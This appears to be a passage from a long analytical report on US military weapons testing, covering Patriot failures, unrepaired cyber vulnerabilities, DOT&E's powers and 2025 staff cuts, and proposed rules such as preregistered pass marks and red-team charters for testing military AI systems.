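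The Army then tested the changes in 2006. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. But the soldiers had not reached the required standard in training, so the result doesn't show whether the new design or their inexperience was to blame. The organisers also rewrote many of the events to work around the soldiers' lack of skill, which made the test even less informative.

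If an Army test reveals a hardware or software fault, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan before the system can go to troops, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. A plan for the human problems found in this test would have had to come from the commands that train soldiers. Those commands do not answer to the programme manager, and the evaluator believed it had no authority to ask them for one. The request to release the new software mostly ignored the human problems, and Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support it on the promise of later repairs.

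By 2007 the Army's air-defence school had begun work on a better training method, and a Patriot unit had tried it out. Hawley called this a tentative first step.

The flight tests of the time also could not have shown whether the Patriot would avoid firing on friendly aircraft. DOT&E's *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2005) describes five tests in a year, all against targets that stood in for ballistic missiles. The Patriot hit its targets in three and missed in two. DOT&E asked the Army to test the Patriot in joint exercises with many types of aircraft, and to buy one or two more simulators that could fill the screens with friendly traffic and verify repairs.

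### The clock error of 1991

The Patriot's computer measured time by counting tenths of a second from the moment it started. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it had to convert that count into seconds, but its 24-bit registers could not hold the result exactly. Each count added an error of slightly less than one ten-millionth of a second. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that the prediction was off by about 55 metres after eight hours and about 687 metres after 100 hours.

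On 11 February 1991 the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the area the radar searched had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system would lose its target at a shift of 50 percent. Since the error grew steadily, a battery would reach that point after about 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this. They assumed that no American crew would run a battery for that long.

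The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, without saying how long that was. On 25 February, the day before the corrected software arrived, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery protecting the area had been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew must have started it by the day of the warning.

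A better warning, telling crews to restart the computer every eight hours, could have removed the error without new software. Restarting took at most 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. This might not have saved the soldiers, because the Patriot could have missed the Scud even with an accurate clock. But the battery never fired, so there was no chance of an interception.

The programmers could act quickly because they worked for the office that controlled the software and because the fault was easy to demonstrate. The Israelis had connected data recorders to their batteries, while American commanders left theirs unused for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. Delivery was slow because the Army had to arrange wartime transport to every Patriot site. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other trouble, and GAO checked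 the corrected arithmetic. The finding is therefore closed, though it came from a battery in use rather than from an exercise.

### Faults that testers found twice

Audits of cybersecurity suggest that the US military often leaves known faults unfixed, so the Patriot may not be an unusual case. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, from 2018, reviewed test reports on weapons under development. One test team found that a programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and used some of the others to take control of the system. The programme's officials said they had found a solution but that "for some reason it had not been implemented", and blamed an error by the contractor. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

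GAO did not name the weapons, and it chose these examples from a larger set of reports, so the 5 percent repair rate may not be typical. The audit does show that a recorded fault can go unrepaired even when the programme has a solution and a contractor. The 19 unrepaired faults also made the second test less useful for finding new ones. Testers with only days or weeks usually take the easiest way in, so they have little reason to look for new faults when known ones still give them access.

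Some delays are sensible. One programme was supposed to install security patches within 21 days of their release, but needed months to test them fully. A bad patch that would do little harm on an office computer could kill the crew of an aircraft. Officials from other programmes didn't believe the findings. They told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had received more information about the design than an attacker would have. The testers answered that the extra information made up for their lack of time, since an attacker could spend years on the system.

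Cyber red teams attack the military's networks during exercises and tests. A 2012 audit found that the organisations they tested did not effectively fix the problems the teams found, and the Pentagon inspector general's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found much the same. Some organisations had not worked out what a vulnerability meant for their mission or set aside resources to repair it, and some had not passed the report to the people concerned. Nobody at the Pentagon was responsible for making sure they acted.

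The public summary says that organisations had fixed some vulnerabilities, partly fixed others and left the rest, but gives no totals. It reports that US Southern Command, which is responsible for military operations in Latin America, supplied evidence of work on 19 of 41 vulnerabilities, or 46 percent. The command may also have worked on some of the other 22 but lacked documents to show the auditors. The evidence does not prove that all 19 repairs worked.

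The audit had some effect. The DoD inspector general made 14 recommendations and by mid-2026 listed four as open, including Southern Command's. The recommendation to put an organisation in charge of fixing red-team findings was no longer on the list, so the Pentagon had probably satisfied the auditors on that point.

DoD OIG reported in 2020 that the department had closed 197 of the 656 recommendations (30 percent) from all of the office's cybersecurity audits, and that some of the open ones dated from 2011. These figures cover audit recommendations rather than faults found in exercises, and some of the recommendations were only weeks old. DoD OIG had also planned a more relevant audit, on whether weapons programmes corrected the vulnerabilities that tests revealed, but it appears to have ended that project in January 2020, judging by the label on its *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by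 DoD Components* (2020).

### The Army's new command network

The Army seems to have acted much faster on its new command network, NGC2. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the official who decided whether the prototype was secure enough to use, wrote that it should be treated as "very high risk". Any authorised user could open any application or data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* reports that one application had 25 serious code flaws and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

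The press obtained the memo within a month, and shares in Palantir, one of the suppliers, fell by more than 7 percent in a day. Anduril, which led the work, called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix. The Sunday Guardian reported that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

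If Garciga was right, the press can't have caused most of the repairs, because the developers had finished them by the time the story appeared. But he was defending a programme that his own office supervised. The most convincing evidence would be a new assessment by Chiulli, and the Army has not published one. Army Cyber Command did assess the network's defences alongside its trials over the following year and passed the findings to the developers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), but those results aren't public either.

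In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's software as the baseline for the network's shared data, after months of trials in which Lockheed Martin had developed a parallel system. The work was part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. After the July exercise, where some hardware overheated, III Armored Corps became the first unit to replace an older network with the new one, Lawrence reported. These decisions show that Army leaders were satisfied, but not that the faults were gone, because leaders can also accept a risk. The U.S. Army has praised the programme for acting with "speed and acceptable risk".

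The Army was much slower to fix an earlier network, WIN-T. Fortune (2016) reports that government overseers criticised its security for several years and that DOT&E warned about it again in 2015. The Army commissioned an outside review and described the improvements as "an ongoing effort". Publicity evidently wasn't enough to get WIN-T fixed quickly. But many units already used WIN-T, whereas NGC2 was a prototype with one division, and software is far easier to change before thousands of people depend on it.

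### Project Maven's exercises

Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, had the chance to improve through repeated exercises. From 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in a series of live-fire exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers worked closely with the developers, who could change the software between exercises and would meet them again within months. The corps also had a strong reason to complain about missed targets because it wanted to use the tool itself.

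It is hard to tell how much the exercises improved the image recognition without running the old and new versions on the same pictures, including some the developers had never seen. The accuracy figures Bloomberg published in 2024 cover only a single period. Maven still did badly in poor weather after several years of exercises, so the exercises may have led to fixes for the faults soldiers met often but not for those that appear mainly in snow or fog.

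Maven was well funded, with Palantir alone holding a $480 million contract for the system, according to BNN Bloomberg. A programme that keeps its funding can afford to repair the same detector many times, while the office responsible for an old transponder has to compete with new aircraft for money.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares seven cases. Some entries are judgements, because the public record seldom shows who paid for a repair or whether anyone set a date for it.

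| Fault | Who could repair it | Who paid | Deadline | Press knew | New test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot clock, 1991 | One project office | Probably that office | A war in progress | No | Yes, after the attack | Repaired, a day late |
| Friend-or-foe signal, before 2003 | Several services and allies | Several budgets | None known | Little | Yes, repeatedly | Left |
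| Patriot crew training, after 2003 | Commands outside the programme | Those commands | None binding | Yes | Yes, in 2006 | Problems recurred |
| 20 vulnerabilities in an unnamed weapon | Programme office and contractor | Not public | Not public | No | Yes | One repaired |
| 41 vulnerabilities at Southern Command | The command | Not public | None known | Only after the audit | Not public | Evidence of work on 19 |
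| Army command network, 2025 | Army programme and its suppliers | Probably the programme | The next trial | Yes | Yes, results not public | Mostly repaired, according to the Army |
| Maven's image recognition | One programme | The programme | The next exercise | Some | Yes | Apparently improved, weak in bad weather |

Of the possible explanations, a deadline fits the results best. In all three cases where a fault was repaired or at least reduced, the system had to work in front of its users on a set date. A clear owner also seems to help but isn't enough. Southern Command was responsible for its own networks and the unnamed weapon had a programme office, yet their faults weren't fixed. Press coverage fits the results poorly, since reporters knew about the Patriot's problems after 2003 and about WIN-T's, and neither system was repaired quickly and completely.

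Retesting doesn't explain why some failures were fixed and others weren't, either, because exercises repeatedly exposed the friend-or-foe problem and it was still left unfixed. But without a second test, the people running the unnamed programme could have gone on believing they had solved its 20 problems.

The difficulty of the repair could explain much of this pattern. A few programmers could correct the Patriot's clock in five days, but making the friend-or-foe signal reliable meant changing equipment on several countries' aircraft. Officials are also more willing to take responsibility for a fault, and to promise a date, when they know they can fix it. The deadline may therefore be a sign that the repair was easy, rather than the reason it was made.

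Seven cases are also too few to separate five possible causes. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each of five meaningless factors was present in each case. There would be a 28 percent chance that at least one factor matched the results in six or more of the seven cases. The real risk of a false pattern is higher, because whoever fills in the table already knows how each case turned out. The cases are not a fair sample either. Two became known because people died and two because auditors investigated, while the evidence for the successes comes largely from people who were proud of them.

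The 2006 Patriot test is a better comparison because it holds more constant. The same evaluator reported hardware and training faults in the same weapon at the same time, but someone had to submit a plan only for the hardware faults. This is one test described by one researcher, and training crews may be harder than changing software. Still, it shows that a well-recorded finding can stall because the person who receives it cannot order the repair. Estimating how often this happens, and testing whether deadlines would prevent it, would require a much larger set of findings, chosen before anyone knew which had been fixed.

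## Independent testers and standing opposing forces

In 2006 John Hawley's team was under heavy pressure to support new Patriot software while crews were still shooting down friendly aircraft in simulations. An obvious defence against such pressure is to give the testing to people whom the programme cannot promote, pay or dismiss. Using independent testers has had mixed results, and one of the most productive series of exercises in American history did not use them.

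### The Fleet Problems

Between 1923 and 1940 the US Navy held 21 Fleet Problems, in which it divided its ships into two sides and gave each commander a mission. The commanders made their own plans, and umpires ruled on what each attack had achieved. In the first Fleet Problem, one aircraft from a battleship stood in for a carrier's air group. It dropped miniature bombs on a dam that feeds the Panama Canal, and the umpires ruled the spillway destroyed.

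In 1929 the carrier Saratoga left its own battle fleet and sent about 70 aircraft on a mock dawn attack against the Panama Canal. The umpires credited the raid with wrecking locks but also ruled that the defenders had sunk the Saratoga, so both the officers who believed in carriers and those who doubted them could cite the exercise as evidence.

Albert Nofi's *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010) describes how commanders explained their decisions to hundreds of other officers after each exercise. Many of the listeners had fought on the other side, so a losing admiral could hardly pretend to have won. Losing also had fairly minor consequences, because the two sides existed only for the exercise and a defeat threatened no company's contract.

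The openness had limits. In a 1938 exercise, Ernest King, who later led the Navy through the war, surprised the defenders of Pearl Harbor with aircraft from the Saratoga. Japanese carriers launched a similar surprise attack in December 1941. Protecting the base was largely the Army's job, so the finding had to pass from one service to another, as the finding about the Patriot did 60 years later.

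The Fleet Problems also missed one of the Navy's worst equipment faults. Its Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet too deep and often failed to explode. In exercises, submarines fired torpedoes with a lighter practice head that held no explosive, which hid both problems. The Bureau of Ordnance designed, built and tested the torpedo itself. According to Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975), the bureau fired only two live shots to test the new magnetic exploder before the war, both in 1926, and one failed.

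When submarine captains complained about their torpedoes in 1942, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the captains. An admiral in Australia then had crews fire torpedoes through a fishing net and measure the height of the holes, which confirmed that the torpedoes ran too deep. The Navy didn't fix the last of the main faults until late 1943. A tester outside the bureau could have run the same net test in 1938. The Navy's Fleet Problem exercises worked well for tactics, on which the officers taking part had no single position to defend, but the bureau was responsible for the torpedo and had a reason to defend it.

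### The National Training Center

In the early 1980s the US Army began sending battalions to fight a permanent opposing force at Fort Irwin, in the California desert. Its troops studied Soviet tactics and drove vehicles modified to look Soviet. Both sides fired lasers instead of shells, and sensors on the vehicles registered the hits. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment has been the opposing force since 1994, and by most accounts it wins the great majority of its battles.

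The regiment has two advantages over Paul Van Riper's Red side in Millennium Challenge. Beating the visitors is its normal work, so a victory doesn't create a crisis for exercise control. It also fights a new unit every few weeks and improves with practice. Visiting commanders know that nearly everyone loses, and the Army treats the visit as training rather than a formal test. In the after-action review, they watch recordings of the battle, which makes it hard to give a flattering account of what happened. Some officers have still believed that a bad performance would hurt their careers.

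The centre was better at exposing failures than at sharing what it learned from them. *National Training Center's Potential Has Not Been Realized*, an official audit from 1986, described the training as valuable but found that the Army had no adequate way to turn the results into lessons for everyone else. The battles were also unrealistic in ways that mattered for equipment. A bush will stop a laser but not a tank shell, so soldiers could learn to trust cover that wouldn't protect them in combat. The opposing force also knew the ground in more detail than any foreign army would.

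A standing opposing force gives testers a baseline that a one-off exercise can't. Suppose visiting brigades normally win 20 percent of their battles, and a brigade with a new AI planning tool wins four out of seven. The chance of doing at least that well by luck alone is about 3 percent. Even so, the tool might not have helped, because a brigade chosen to show off new equipment may also get the best officers and extra preparation. The Army could check by randomly choosing several brigades to use the tool and several to go without it, then having them all fight the same opposing force.

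The opposing force also has to be free to study the machine. If the force is told to fight like a Russian regiment in 2022, it will behave much as the software's developers expect. A few of its soldiers should have weeks to look for simple ways to fool the machine, such as hiding under a cardboard box.

### Sergeant York and the Bradley

The power to tell Congress that a weapon didn't work grew out of disputes over particular weapons in the 1980s. Neither the Fleet Problems nor Fort Irwin gave anyone that power.

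The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft vehicle that Ford Aerospace built on a tank chassis. Its computer picked out aircraft on radar, ranked them by threat and aimed the guns, and the gunner fired them. According to press accounts, the turret swung towards a stand full of officers at a demonstration in 1982, and the company blamed water from washing the vehicle. The Army still ordered the Sergeant York into production that year.

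Congress created DOT&E in September 1983, after the Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The letter cites the Sergeant York's test failures and the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam as reasons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) traces the office to early problems with the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. Both accounts may be right, since the Sergeant York and the Bradley were both in trouble at the time.

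Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not fill the director's post until 1985. That spring the Army put the Sergeant York through operational tests, and in August Weinberger cancelled it after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion. He said the tests had shown only marginal gains over existing guns. He also pointed out that new Soviet helicopters could fire from beyond the Sergeant York's range, so he might have cancelled it even if its computer had worked perfectly.

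The Bradley dispute was about what counts as a realistic test. James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the Defense Secretary's office, wanted to fire Soviet-type weapons at Bradleys carrying fuel and ammunition. By his account in *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), the Army preferred computer models and partial tests, and in early trials it filled the fuel tanks with water. The soldiers inside mainly needed to know whether the vehicle would burn. The Army's argument against full tests was that if the first shot burns the vehicle out, engineers learn that it burns but can't use it for a second shot.

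This account is Burton's own, and he nearly lost his post over the tests, but Congress took his side on the main point. A 1986 law requires realistic live-fire tests of vehicles like the Bradley, loaded for combat, before full production. The Army also gave the Bradley more armour and linings to catch fragments. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) dates DOT&E's responsibility for live-fire testing to 1986, but the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* suggests that the director's duty to monitor these tests came in 1994.

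A realistic test of an autonomous vehicle would use its combat software and real radio links, under jamming, with the safety operator's override switched off unless troops will have one too.

### What DOT&E can and can't do

The director is a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Current law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, lets the director send observers to any operational test and see any Pentagon record needed for the job. The director may speak directly to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval, and must answer requests from Congress. Every year the office reports to Congress on its tests, including any requirements that the Pentagon waived. If that report is restricted, the office must also supply an unrestricted version.

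These powers would have helped in several of the earlier cases. An observer could have recorded that the Army rewrote events in the 2006 Patriot test to suit untrained crews. But the right to see simulation data would not have covered Millennium Challenge, because the Pentagon wasn't using that exercise as an operational test.

The office has less power to stop a weapon than people often think. The law requires large programmes to finish an operational test before full production, and the director then reports on the results, according to Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*. The Pentagon can still buy the weapon after a damning report. It can even send a weapon to troops before the report exists, in which case the director reports afterwards, under the older text in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399*. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*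 therefore overstates the office's power when it reports that no weapon can enter full production without its sign-off.

The director approves test plans and seldom rejects one. The office approved 87 individual test plans and 28 broader test strategies in fiscal year 2025 and rejected one of each, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Those figures understate its influence, because it often attached conditions to its approvals, such as testing every intended capability. The president can remove the director but must give Congress his reasons.

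In December 2025 Congress gave the director a new first duty, to ensure that operational testing "supports" the objectives of the acquisition system. A director could take this as an instruction to find faults early, when they are cheap to fix, but a programme manager who is behind schedule will probably take it to mean that testing should not delay the programme.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). It limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended all contractor support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

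GAO counted authorised civilian posts before the order, just after it, and again once the office had regained some of them:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
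| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give different figures for the office's staff before the order. CBS News gives 118 civilians. Military Times, reporting on the same GAO audit, gives 126 authorised posts, and an official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The figures probably count different things, such as filled and authorised posts. Depending on the figure used, the order cut civilian staff by 63 to 76 percent.

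Staff salaries can account for only a small part of the $300 million, since cutting 96 posts would save less than $30 million a year even if each cost $300,000. Most of the money went to contractors, above all the specialists at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so the cut mainly removed expertise. Nobody has published the calculation behind the $300 million, which is about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon has since proposed to spend in 2027. The Pentagon's better argument is about delay, because the lives lost when a useful weapon arrives a year late can matter more than $300 million.

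The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. GAO found several reasons, including completed tests, cancellations, mergers and the office's own judgement that some programmes no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three before the cuts to 3.8 in January 2026, and some staff told GAO that they were covering kinds of warfare they didn't know.

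On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon told Senator Warren that the list had 251 programmes. Two days later the office published a new list without 94 of them, according to an earlier letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). The 94 included several space programmes that might become part of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. The letter mentions press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome. Retaliation would be a serious abuse, but neither the letter nor the GAO audit proves that it happened.

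Former officials disagreed about how much harm the cuts would do. Greg Zacharias, once the office's chief scientist, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission", and described the cuts' appeal to contractors as "No testers, no failures." William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, said the services' own testers might lack the clout to get a problem fixed. But Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called the office valuable but "burdensome", and thought trimming its scope might make sense.

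The services run the tests, and DOT&E supplies a second opinion. For that reason, a former senior official quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* doubted that the cuts would make equipment less safe. But the second opinion is most useful when a service has a reason to like its own result. The Mark 14 torpedo did not get a second opinion until a submarine admiral supplied one.

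Some of the forecasts were too pessimistic. Robert Behler, who led the office in President Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could produce the annual report. The office did produce it, though with somewhat more staff by then. The report came out in March 2026, after the legal deadline of 31 January, and ran to nearly 400 pages, compared with 498 the year before. The office was still willing to report poor results. It judged only four of 11 systems fully effective in operation, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. With so few systems, chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in five, so it isn't evidence that the testers had become harsher.

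More worryingly, ten of the year's 28 system evaluations lacked the data to fully judge at least one major question. The staff cuts can't be the whole cause, since they came two-thirds of the way through the fiscal year. The report attributes the gaps to early tests and early fielding.

GAO concluded in June 2026 that the office had less capacity to oversee tests, but GAO had no confirmed case of a missed fault. Such a case could take years to appear, and investigators would struggle to prove that the missing staff would have found the fault.

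### Congress's response

Congress objected to the cuts but did not reverse them. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said they would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy". The defence act of December 2025 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also bars the Pentagon from cutting seven test programmes, including the cyber assessments, before October 2027 unless it sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. The act sets no minimum number of staff, so the Pentagon can argue that 45 is enough.

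Lawmakers also asked the office to report, within 60 days of a spending law's enactment, on the effects of the reorganisation, but it had not done so by May 2026. That summer the House passed a defence bill for 2027 that, according to Bill Sponsor, included a section on the office's deputy directors. Hegseth's order had abolished the deputies' senior rank, which had let them deal with the services' generals on more equal terms. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor, and in mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group (POGO, 2026).

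At the end of July 2026 the office's annual reports disappeared from its public website, and readers now needed a military identity card to see them. A Pentagon official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. AI does make that easier, so the argument may justify more care with future reports, but it is weak for old ones, which any foreign intelligence service could have downloaded years ago. POGO found the files still on the Pentagon's server on 17 August, though nothing linked to them, and posted its own copies.

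Warren and Congressman Donald Norcross demanded an explanation by 26 August. Defense News describes online publication as a legal obligation. The section of law that governs the office requires an unrestricted version for Congress but doesn't mention a website, an omission Congress could settle with a one-sentence amendment.

### AI outside the major programmes

The law was written for tanks and aircraft, which cost enough to count as major programmes, but AI systems often don't. Many new systems also use the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes, the middle tier of acquisition. In the 2024 fiscal year Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these efforts, but in February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Those 15 may well be the largest or riskiest, but most of the others have no independent tester at the Pentagon level.

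DOT&E's staff told GAO that the services might use the fast route to avoid operational tests. The staff have an interest in saying so, and GAO did not name a service that had done it. But the services clearly have an incentive, especially since Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 ranks projects by speed. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies and left gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which testers need to find out how a drone behaves under jamming.

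The director can fill part of this gap because the law lets the director designate any acquisition programme as a major one for oversight. The office's criteria include a high level of interest from Congress, so a small AI targeting tool could already qualify. But the office has five posts for all of land warfare, so adding one programme means neglecting another. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring oversight of the middle tier.

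Congress has begun to require assessments of individual systems by name, an approach that works only for systems legislators know about. The December 2025 act orders the office to assess the Joint Fires Network, which links targeting data across the services, and the command system for homeland missile defence. For software bought through the special acquisition route for software, the assessment must follow a separate testing process.

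Amy Henninger, who became director in March 2026, has a background in AI and software. In her written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, she promised not to let the services influence her oversight decisions and favoured continuous testing of middle-tier programmes. She also wanted the office to go beyond "merely validating programs" and help speed them up. Early advice from testers can prevent expensive mistakes, but it also gives the testers a stake in the design, so an official who advises a team on its drone should not later judge it.

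### Britain and China

Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle programme shows what can happen when independent testers have no reliable way to reach senior decision-makers. General Dynamics was building 589 vehicles for £5.5 billion. During trials, noise and vibration harmed some of the soldiers on board. Members of the Army's trials unit and government scientists raised concerns, but the programme continued for a long time before ministers understood how serious the problem was.

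The barrister Clive Sheldon reviewed the affair for the Ministry of Defence in 2023. He blamed poor communication and a reluctance to pass on bad news, and found that officials had given too little weight to the soldiers' complaints because the soldiers weren't experts. Britain has no equivalent of DOT&E with a legal duty to send test results to Parliament. The National Audit Office reports to Parliament on such programmes, but it examines costs and management and has no permanent office for judging tests.

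The ministry accepted most of Sheldon's recommendations, at least in principle. In November 2025, a few weeks after it declared the first Ajax units ready, about 30 soldiers reported symptoms on an exercise, and the Army stopped using the vehicle while it investigated. This second episode came to light within days, which suggests that soldiers had become quicker to report problems or commanders quicker to listen, but not that the vehicle had been fixed.

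China's army has chosen a standing opposing force instead. In 2014 its "Blue" brigade at the Zhurihe base in Inner Mongolia beat six of seven visiting brigades, according to state media. Chinese military newspapers have also criticised units for scripting exercises to guarantee a win and please inspectors. Publishing defeats was safe because it supported the leadership's campaign for realistic training. An editor would take a much larger risk by publishing the failure of a weapon that the same leaders had praised. Foreign readers can therefore learn from these reports that Chinese officers recognise the problem of scripting, but not how often their drones fail.

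### Are independent testers slow, unrealistic or biased?

Some of the delay that people blame on testers comes from the faults they find. If a drone crashes in a test and engineers need six months to repair it, the tester has lengthened the schedule only by revealing the fault. As for delay caused by the oversight itself, a 2015 government audit, *DOD Operational Testing*, concluded that DOT&E's oversight had led to few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and time. However, the audit is now old, and a month's delay matters more for software than for a ship.

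The cuts could themselves cause delay, because the law still requires approved test plans for major programmes. If eight plans arrive each month and the cuts reduce the number staff can review from ten to seven, the backlog grows by one plan a month. A former official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* warned that the cuts risked slower programmes and shortcuts in testing.

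The complaint about realism is partly right, and DOT&E makes it too. In its 2025 report, the office rated ten of 26 test efforts as only partly adequate or worse, for reasons including limited ranges, unrepresentative equipment and poor simulations. An unrealistic test can also make a weapon look better than it is, as when it is tested in a desert without a working jammer. These problems justify paying for better ranges, but not having fewer people check.

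Bias is harder to rule out, because testers look good when they find something. But a biased tester can still be very informative if readers know the direction of the bias. Suppose half of all systems are sound. The programme office says that every system works, so its reports don't help readers tell the sound ones from the faulty ones. An overcritical tester reports a serious failure in 90 percent of the faulty systems, and wrongly in 30 percent of the sound ones. After an adverse report, the chance that the system is sound drops from 50 percent to 25. After a clean report, it rises to about 88 percent, because the tester misses only 10 percent of faulty systems.

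The drawback is that the tester condemns three in every ten sound systems. A programme manager should be able to challenge such a report by asking for the raw data and a repeat of the failed runs, and the law already lets the services attach their comments to DOT&E's annual report. The Pentagon could also measure the bias by comparing the office's past verdicts with how the weapons later performed in combat. It could start with the 167 verdicts on effectiveness from the nine years before 2025.

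## Rules that would protect an adversarial test of military AI

Honest testers can still lose an argument about which failure rate goes in the summary. Suppose the US Navy is testing a self-steering boat that searches for mines ahead of crewed ships. The boat must follow a ten-mile lane, and a run fails if the boat leaves the lane for any reason. The Navy requires a failure rate below 20 percent. Testers make 60 runs, and a red team jams the boat's satellite navigation in 30 of them. The boat fails nine times, always under jamming.

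Its failure rate is 15 percent overall and 30 percent under jamming. The overall rate depends on how many runs the testers chose to jam. If they had jammed only ten of the 60, they would have expected three failures, or 5 percent. In a war where the enemy jammed four missions out of five, the Navy should expect 24 percent of missions to fail. All nine failures fell in the jammed half, which is very unlikely to be luck, because the chance of that would be about one in 1,000 if jamming had no effect.

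An official who wants the boat to pass will prefer to report the 15 percent and leave out the 30 percent. Six rules, applied in the order in which a test runs, would make that omission much harder. Much of the evidence for them comes from medicine, psychology, civil aviation and software security, so it supports their use in weapons tests only by analogy.

### Register the aims and pass marks

Before the first run, the testers write down the conditions, the definition of a failure and the pass mark, and deposit the plan with someone outside the programme. For the boat, the pass mark is at most two failures in each set of 30 runs. A boat that truly fails 20 percent of the time would have a 4 percent chance of meeting that mark in a given set. Because the mark applies to each set separately, nobody can use the 30 clean runs to offset the failures under jamming.

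This rule is meant to stop organizers from choosing the measure of success after seeing the results. Joint Forces Command could do this in Millennium Challenge because its definition of success covered almost any outcome.

The best-known evidence for registering outcomes in advance is from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of heart-disease treatments and supplements, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register that outcome in advance, only two did. In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a benefit on another cardiovascular measure, which they might once have presented as the main result. But other things changed over the same period. For example, ordinary care improved, which made it harder for new treatments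 to do better.

In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined registered reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 percent of 71 registered reports, compared with 96 percent of 152 ordinary articles. Registration probably explains some of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because researchers may choose the registered format for riskier ideas. Nobody has run the same comparison on weapons tests.

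Registration takes a few days of staff time and leaves testers less flexibility. They should still report surprises, but label them as unplanned. If the plan is secret, the office can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Anyone who later sees the plan can recalculate the code and confirm that the plan hasn't changed. Outsiders also learn from the hash that a test is coming, so they have more reason to be suspicious if they never hear the result.

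The easiest way to evade the rule is to register a lenient pass mark, such as "fewer than 12 failures in 60 runs", which the boat would meet. A programme office could also rehearse in private, discover the trouble with jamming, and then register a test with almost no jamming. The plan should list all earlier trials, and someone outside the programme should approve the test conditions.

### Give the red team a charter

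A charter sets out what the red team may do, where and when. It also names the one person who may overrule the team and the grounds for doing so. Each time that person intervenes, the control staff record the time and the reason, and the testers report the affected runs separately.

Suppose the boat fails five of its first 12 jammed runs. The exercise director, worried about wasting the week, orders the red team to halve the jammer's power, and the boat then completes the other 18 runs. The director can now report five failures in 30 runs, or 17 percent, which is within the Navy's limit. Under the charter, only the range safety officer could have given that order, and only to protect people or shipping. The report would still show five failures in 12 runs at full power, or 42 percent, and would list the 18 easier runs separately.

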